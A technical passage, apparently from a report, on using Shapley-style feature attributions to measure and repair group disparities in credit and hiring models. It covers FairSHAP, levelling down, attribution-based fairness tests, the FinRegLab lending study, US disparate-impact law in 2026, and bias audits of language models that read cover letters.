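| Advertisement | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Unique information | I(Z;Ŷ∣X_c) | I(Z;Ŷ∣X_c,X′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter: visible bias in past decisions | Lowers M*, at a high cost in accuracy | Little effect | Lowers M* at less cost | Slightly better | Best |
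| Editor: a critical feature masks the bias | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers M* and accuracy | Lowers M* and accuracy |
| Website manager: a non-critical feature masks it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers M* |
| Editor: no bias in past decisions | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers accuracy, slightly raises M* | Lowers accuracy, slightly raises M* |

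The reporter job example illustrates the case for exempting critical features. Native English speakers have an advantage on both a writing score, which is critical, and a score based on the websites people visit, which is not. The demographic parity penalty reduces the weight of both scores, so the network loses useful information about writing. Equalized odds has almost no effect, because the network already reproduces the past decisions with about 99% accuracy, and a perfect copy of biased decisions satisfies equalized odds.

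In the last row, both conditional penalties reduced the network's accuracy even though there was no disparity to remove. To choose the right penalty, a developer needs some idea of whether the bias is masked, which is often what they were hoping to find out. Dutta and colleagues show the losses in accuracy as curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

They also tried the penalties on the Adult census data, with λ = 4 and working hours again as the critical feature. As intended, the unique-information penalty reduced the unique information about sex but left most of I(Z;Ŷ). An employer using it would therefore keep most of the original gap between men and women and would have to defend working hours as the reason.

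### Repairs guided by attribution

Other methods use attributions to decide which data to change. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, starts from a trained model that uses the protected attribute and measures how much each person's prediction changes when only that attribute is switched. The method then works as follows:

1. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome.
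2. Use the Shapley value to divide the person's sensitivity to the switch among their features.
3. Where a feature's share is at least 0.05, replace its value with the matched person's value.
4. Retrain the model on the altered data.

The edits are few: about 0.1% of the training data for Adult and 1% for COMPAS. Bian compared the result with deleting the protected attribute and with two standard ways of altering the features, one of which is Disparate Impact Remover. Demographic parity gaps, in percentage points, were:

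| Data and protected attribute | No repair | Attribute deleted | Disparate Impact Remover | FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.1 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 15.6 |
| Adult, race | 10.3 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| COMPAS, sex | 15.5 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 14.4 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| German Credit, sex | 5.1 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Default Credit, sex | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

FairSHAP never widened a gap, and accuracy never fell by more than a percentage point. But most of each gap usually remained. For sex in the COMPAS data, deleting the attribute worked better, although the results varied by several points between test splits.

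One reason for the modest gains is that FairSHAP scores features by their contribution to each prediction's sensitivity to the protected attribute, not by their contribution to the gap between groups, which can also come through proxies. On Adult, the other standard repair, Correlation Remover, reduced the average sensitivity to a switch of sex to zero, but the gap was still 18.2 points.

To test whether the Shapley values helped, Bian kept the matching and made about the same number of edits, but chose the features at random. The gap between men and women was 18.2 points on Adult, 15.4 on COMPAS and 7.1 on German Credit, between two and four points wider than when the features were chosen by Shapley value. The difference was only 0.3 points on Default Credit and almost zero on a larger census dataset. Bian suggests that Shapley estimates become less reliable when the data has many columns.

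The study did not include a model trained under a fairness constraint. The nearest comparison is the equalized odds correction that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied to Adult, which cut the gap in true positive rates between men and women from about 24 points to 2. FairSHAP reduced the same kind of gap from 7.4 points to 3.9. The correction removed a much larger share of the gap without using attribution, but the two started from very different models, so this doesn't settle which is better.

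Fairness constraints also don't work by suppressing the highest-scoring feature. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) trained classifiers on the Adult dataset without race or sex as inputs, and tightened a fairness constraint until the racial group with the lower rate of favourable predictions received them at 96% of the other group's rate, up from 44%. Marital status, initially the most important feature, stayed about as important, while education and capital gains became less important and age became more important. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that a demographic parity constraint generally spread the Shapley contributions over more features and left redundant interactions between features mostly unchanged.

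Some methods include the attributions in the training objective. Popoola and Sheppard describe the Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (2023), which optimises accuracy, group fairness and the fairness of explanations together. They also describe equalized explainability, which requires feature attributions to have the same distribution in every group. With Shapley values and a common baseline, this is stricter than demographic parity, because a person's score is the baseline plus the sum of their attributions. In the income and savings example, both features differ between the groups, so the only linear score that satisfies it is a constant.

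If a lender only wants a smaller gap and is free to constrain the training, attribution adds nothing. Constrained training finds the best weights itself, as it did when the constrained model explained 90% of the variance and the model without income explained 80%. For linear models, a closed-form correction can find them without a search. Attribution is more useful when the remedy isn't a change of weights. If a large share of the gap comes from job history, for example, someone can check whether the records understate women's employment, which constraining the model would not reveal.

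### Levelling down

Narrowing the gap can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give an example in which income raises the acceptance rates of both men and women, but raises men's more. Reducing the role of income narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status instead raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap by accepting fewer men and more women. A policymaker who dislikes inequality but doesn't want to harm women would prefer to act on marital status, even if both features contribute equally to the gap.

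What replaces the feature also matters. The employer with two tests could blank the first test in three ways:

| First test | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | 48% | 20% | 28 points |
| Everyone passes | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Result of a random applicant | 39% | 26% | 13 points |
| Everyone fails | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The action that reduces the gap most is also the worst for both groups, but an auditor who reported only the last column would recommend it.

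Amri-Jouidel and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two situations by comparing a feature's separate contributions for men and women, but the women's figure also depends on the men's rate. Suppose a feature raises men's acceptance rate by 20 points and women's by 5, in groups of equal size. Its contribution for women is then negative (−1.25 points before dividing by the baseline), even though women's acceptance rate would fall by 5 points if the lender stopped using the feature. Reporting the change in each group's own rate is safer.

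Ordinary corrections can level down too. The published figures for the equalized odds correction on Adult, together with the numbers of high-earning men and women in the test data, imply that the true positive rate for men fell from about 84% to 69% and the rate for women rose from about 60% to 66%. The drop for men accounts for more than two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

Keeping the total number of approvals fixed is one safeguard, because the two groups' approval rates cannot then both fall. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* adjusts the cutoff after changing a feature so that the bank grants as many loans as before. The employer could do something similar after dropping the first test. Half of all applicants would qualify, but the employer has places for only 34%. If it chose at random among those who qualify, it would approve about 41% of group A and 27% of group B. The gap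 would halve to about 14 points, and group B's approval rate would be 7 points higher than under the original rule.

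## What the scores can prove in an audit or a court

A lender might offer feature scores as evidence that no input to its model puts one group at a disadvantage, and a plaintiff might offer them as evidence that one does.

### Equal attributions and equal decisions

One test of fairness compares each feature's attributions between groups. A model passes if every feature, such as income, raises and lowers scores by the same amounts in both groups. Carlos Mougan and four co-authors prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that passing this test does not guarantee demographic parity, and that a model with demographic parity can fail it.

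In one counterexample, the score is X₁ − X₂, where the features X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits. People whose two features match are in group B, and everyone else is in group A.

| X₁ | X₂ | Group | Attribution to X₁ | Attribution to X₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B | −½ | +½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | B | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | A | +½ | +½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | A | −½ | −½ | −1 |

In both groups, each feature's attribution is +½ half the time and −½ the other half. But a person's group can be determined exactly from the score. A lender that approved scores above zero would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

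The shares of the gap in average scores are still correct here, because the average score is zero in both groups, but they don't describe approvals. If the auditor explains the yes-or-no decisions instead of the score, each feature's Shapley share is 25 points, and the shares add up to the 50-point gap. An expert witness should therefore explain the same output that the complaint is about.

Conversely, individual features can show disparities that cancel in the total score. Suppose a lender adds two test results. Group A averages 2 on the first test and −2 on the second, group B averages the reverse, and the totals have the same distribution in both groups. Demographic parity holds, even though the first test favours group A by 4 points and the second favours group B by the same amount. A plaintiff who showed the court only the first test would leave out the gap on the second that exactly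 offsets it.

### A joint test for equal treatment

The paper instead defines equal treatment as independence between the protected attribute and the whole list of a person's attributions, taken together. Like equalized explainability in the previous section, this condition guarantees demographic parity.

To test it, the auditor trains a second model, the "inspector", to guess people's groups from their attributions. The result is the inspector's AUC on new records, where 0.5 means it does no better than chance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes the test for checking models already in use, because it does not need true outcomes.

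The researchers tried the test on US census data with several prediction tasks and pairs of racial groups. They also trained inspectors on the predictions alone, which tests for demographic parity:

| Groups compared | Prediction | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | Income | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| White and Black | Income | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Black and Mixed | Income | 0.60 | 0.52 |
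| Asian and Black | Commute over 20 minutes | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the attributions contain information about the group, but the predictions contain almost none. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the AUC from attributions was 0.501, with a 95% interval of 0.494 to 0.507, so the method did not find differences where none existed.

A failed test is weaker evidence than the name "equal treatment" suggests. In a linear model, the attributions differ between groups whenever the features the model uses do. A lender that scored everyone by the same formula, based only on income, would fail if the groups had different incomes. Many people would say this lender treats applicants equally and that the inequality is in their incomes. On the income data, the model failed the test for every pair of racial groups, as almost any useful model would.

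Whether a model passes depends on the type of inspector used. For one model, the AUC was 0.82 with logistic regression and 0.63 with a decision tree. Logistic regression was the researchers' usual choice, but it would miss their own counterexample in the table above. No weighted sum of the two attributions can separate the groups there, so its AUC would be exactly 0.5. A decision tree that used both features would identify every person's group. An auditor should try several types of inspector, report the highest AUC on new records, and allow for having tried several.

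### Identical decisions with different verdicts

Another common test switches the protected attribute in the model's input and checks whether the decision changes. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that if the data contains a proxy, two models can agree on the decision for every real person while only one fails this test.

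Their main example uses German credit records in which no single woman applied for a car loan. Suppose one lender approves single people who apply for car loans, and another approves only single men who do. Both lenders approve the same applicants in these records, but changing an approved man's sex to female would change only the second lender's decision.

Sonna and Grastien therefore also look at the minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision. If that set never mentions sex but fits only men among real applicants, they count it as proxy discrimination. On this definition, both lenders are biased. The approach is sensible, but it relies on knowing which combinations of features are impossible. Single women do buy cars, so their absence from one bank's records might only reflect the sample or how the bank recorded marital status.

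Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation produced after the fact can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An interested party can also distort attributions through its choice of model, method or data.

### A test of commercial tools on credit models

The most detailed public test of these scores in lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), from FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Stanford's business school. The team used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained four models to predict default: two with 44 features each (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two with 652 each (a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which is a set of decision trees).

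Companies that sell diagnostic tools received the models and data, although the credit bureau hid the names of some features. Six companies listed the ten features that contributed most to the disparity between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The researchers added three lists made with open-source tools.

They then tested the lists in two ways. In one test, they reweighted the applicants until the groups had the same distribution of the top three named features. In the other, they changed only the ten named features, each in the direction that should help minority applicants. They measured disparity by the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority approval rate divided by the majority rate. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and lenders often use 0.8 as a benchmark.

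| Model | Rise in ratio: three named features equalised | Rise in ratio: three random features equalised | Ratio before changing the ten named features | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Small neural network | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Large neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Equalising the named features helped in all four models, and more than equalising random ones did. Changing the named features alone worked well in the two small models but usually made things worse in the large ones. For XGBoost, only 4% of the lists led to a better ratio.

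The tests differ because features are correlated. Reweighting people by their number of bankruptcies also changes how many have missed payments, so the reweighting test attributes to a named feature the effects of everything correlated with it. The other test changes only the model's inputs, and in a large model the same change can help some applicants and hurt others. A list of drivers for a large model is therefore better evidence about how the applicants differ than about what would happen if the lender changed a few inputs.

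When the researchers equalised one named feature, tools based on SHAP beat a random choice 98% of the time, compared with 19% for tools that ignored how much the model relied on each feature. Two of the weaker tools used versions of "leave-one-out", a method that removes one feature's influence at a time. Lenders have widely used it with older models.

For the two large models, pairs of the SHAP-based tools shared an average of only 2.1 features out of ten, and even the most reliable tools shared only 5.7. Blattner and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement disappears when related features count as one, but in their figures this raised agreement among the most reliable tools only to about 6.7. Two honest experts could therefore give a court quite different lists for the same model. An expert's claim about a group of related features, such as everything about late mortgage payments,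 is easier to defend than a claim about a single column.

The study could not check the lists against the true causes of the disparity, because those causes were unknown. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and the tools date from 2023 or earlier.

### Where feature scores enter a legal claim

In United States law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. Blattner and colleagues describe three steps in a lending case.

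**The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.** Interventional attribution fits this step best, because the practice is something the lender does. When features overlap heavily, it may be impossible to single one out. In employment cases under Title VII, the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

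**The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.** This usually means showing that a feature predicts default and has an understandable connection to it. A feature's share of the disparity is not evidence of either, so the lender needs separate evidence that the feature predicts default. Splitting the disparity into exempt and non-exempt parts doesn't justify a feature either, because the split requires a list of features that someone has already justified.

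**The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.** Lenders have traditionally looked for alternatives by dropping or transforming the features with the largest shares of the disparity. In the FinRegLab study, models retrained without those features were not significantly fairer and often predicted much worse, while automated searches found fairer models that lost less accuracy. The best evidence at this step is therefore a working alternative model.

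Lenders must also give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. These reasons explain individual rejections, and a common reason need not contribute to the gap in rejection rates between groups. Suppose a lender rejects 20% of group A and 40% of group B. It rejects 10% of each group for high debt, and the remaining rejections are for a short credit history. High debt explains half of group A's rejections and a quarter of group B's, but none of the 20-point gap.

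A regulator could do this calculation for a real lender by counting rejections for each reason as a share of all applicants in each group. If every rejected applicant has one principal reason, the differences between the groups' shares add up exactly to the gap in rejection rates. But many applicants have both high debt and a short history, so the result depends on which reason the lender lists first.

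The reasons given for a rejection may not help applicants much either. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies to suggest changes that would get rejected applicants approved within a year. The changes worked for 80% of applicants on average with the logistic regression. With XGBoost, they worked for 36%, even though the tools suggested an average of 62 changes per person. For roughly a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the features cited in those reasons.

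### The legal position in late 2026

The federal government no longer supports the three steps in most consumer lending. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule removed an "effects test" that had been in the regulations since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) by NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change. An executive order of April 2025 had told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement.

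Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Feature scores are poor evidence of intent, because a postcode variable can account for a large share of the disparity whether the lender wanted to exclude a group or never thought about it. An investigator can still use the score to decide which variable to ask about, and internal emails or testing records may show why the lender added it.

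Disparate-impact claims are still possible, however. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims, and the CFPB's rule does not change that. Employees can also still bring them under Title VII, which includes the doctrine in its text.

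Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose own laws still recognise disparate impact in lending. The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest, which concerned a single variable, was a state case. A national lender therefore still has reason to calculate feature scores, though state officials and private plaintiffs are now more likely than federal examiners to ask for them.

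Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) does not include the duty to give reasons to rejected applicants among the three major changes it lists. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and provides a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision. Like the American duty, this right concerns a decision about one person, and the explanation need not reveal anything about a gap between groups.

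### Sampling error, missing labels and reference data

A model with hundreds of features will produce some large scores by chance. If an auditor tested all 652 features in the FinRegLab models at the usual 5% level, and none of them contributed to the gap, about 33 would appear significant. Correcting for this with the standard Bonferroni method roughly doubles the margin of error needed for each feature, so it takes about four times as many applicants to establish a share of the same size. The auditor can reduce that number by using half the records to choose a few features and testing only those on the other half.

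Lenders often don't know their applicants' race. Blattner and colleagues inferred it from surnames and locations using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method. If the errors were purely random, they would shrink every feature's measured contribution to the gap in the same proportion. With two equal groups and 15% of people mislabelled in each, a true 20-point gap would appear as 14 points.

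Errors related to location are worse because they distort the shares. Suppose 80% of group A live in the north of a city, 80% of group B live in the south, and the groups are equally large. An auditor without group labels counts everyone in the north as group A and everyone in the south as group B:

| What the lender does | True gap | Gap the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% in the north and 40% in the south | 12 points | 20 points |
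| Approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, wherever they live | 20 points | 12 points |

The inferred labels exaggerate disparity that comes from location and understate disparity from other sources. Real methods also use surnames, which reduces the distortion. The FinRegLab models did not use location as an input, but any credit feature that varies by neighbourhood could have received too large a share of the disparity. Where possible, an auditor should collect self-reported race for a sample of applicants and check whether the ranking of features changes.

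The choice of reference data (the people whose values replace an absent feature) changed the shares for the employer with two tests. In a linear model, this choice does not affect the shares of a gap if both groups have the same reference.

Using a different reference for each group can hide a disparity completely. For the lender that adds two test results, *Beyond Demographic Parity* compares each person with the average of their own group. Every feature's average attribution is then zero in both groups, and only the shapes of the distributions differ. The two 4-point differences reappear when both groups are compared with a common reference. A court should ask which people the expert used as the reference and whether another reasonable choice would change the answer.

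### Decisions made from free text

A language model that reads cover letters has no fixed list of features across which an auditor could divide the gap between groups. The auditor can still measure the gap, and can change part of a letter and rerun the model, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the neighbourhood fields in mortgage applications.

Changing one item at a time is less reliable in free text than in a table, because letters often repeat the same information. Suppose a model approves women 10 percentage points less often than men, and can recognise them from either their first name or the pronouns in a reference. Changing only the name or only the pronouns has no effect, because the other still reveals the applicant's sex. The auditor has to change every sign of the applicant's sex together to detect the 10-point difference.

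One passage can also contain several facts. Deleting "captain of the women's rugby team" removes evidence of leadership as well as of sex, so a change in the decision could be due to either. Replacing "women's" with "men's" comes closer to isolating sex. *PopResume* avoids much of this difficulty by assembling its résumés from known parts. With real documents, the auditor has to decide how to divide the text, and different divisions can give different shares.

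If the auditor has only the letters and decisions, people who don't know the applicants' groups could turn the text into columns by recording years of experience, qualifications and relevant skills from each letter. The auditor can then calculate potential contributions for those columns and see how much of the disparity they leave unexplained. Treating the full text as one feature would leave almost nothing unexplained, because a letter usually reveals so much about its writer's group.

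The most defensible evidence from a text-based system is therefore the effect of a specified edit on a specified set of documents. Such tests can be precise. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 letters, each in a male and a female version, and the model approves only the male version of 80 letters and only the female version of 30. The approval rate is then 5 percentage points higher for the male versions, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. If the auditor instead used 1,000 letters for men and 1,000 different letters for women, and approval rates were near 50%, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and a 5-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance.

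Language models can also give different answers to the same letter. This randomness adds noise but does not favour either version of the letter on average. The auditor should submit some pairs of identical letters to see how often the decisions differ. The auditor should also record the exact version of the model, because the results may not apply to its replacement.
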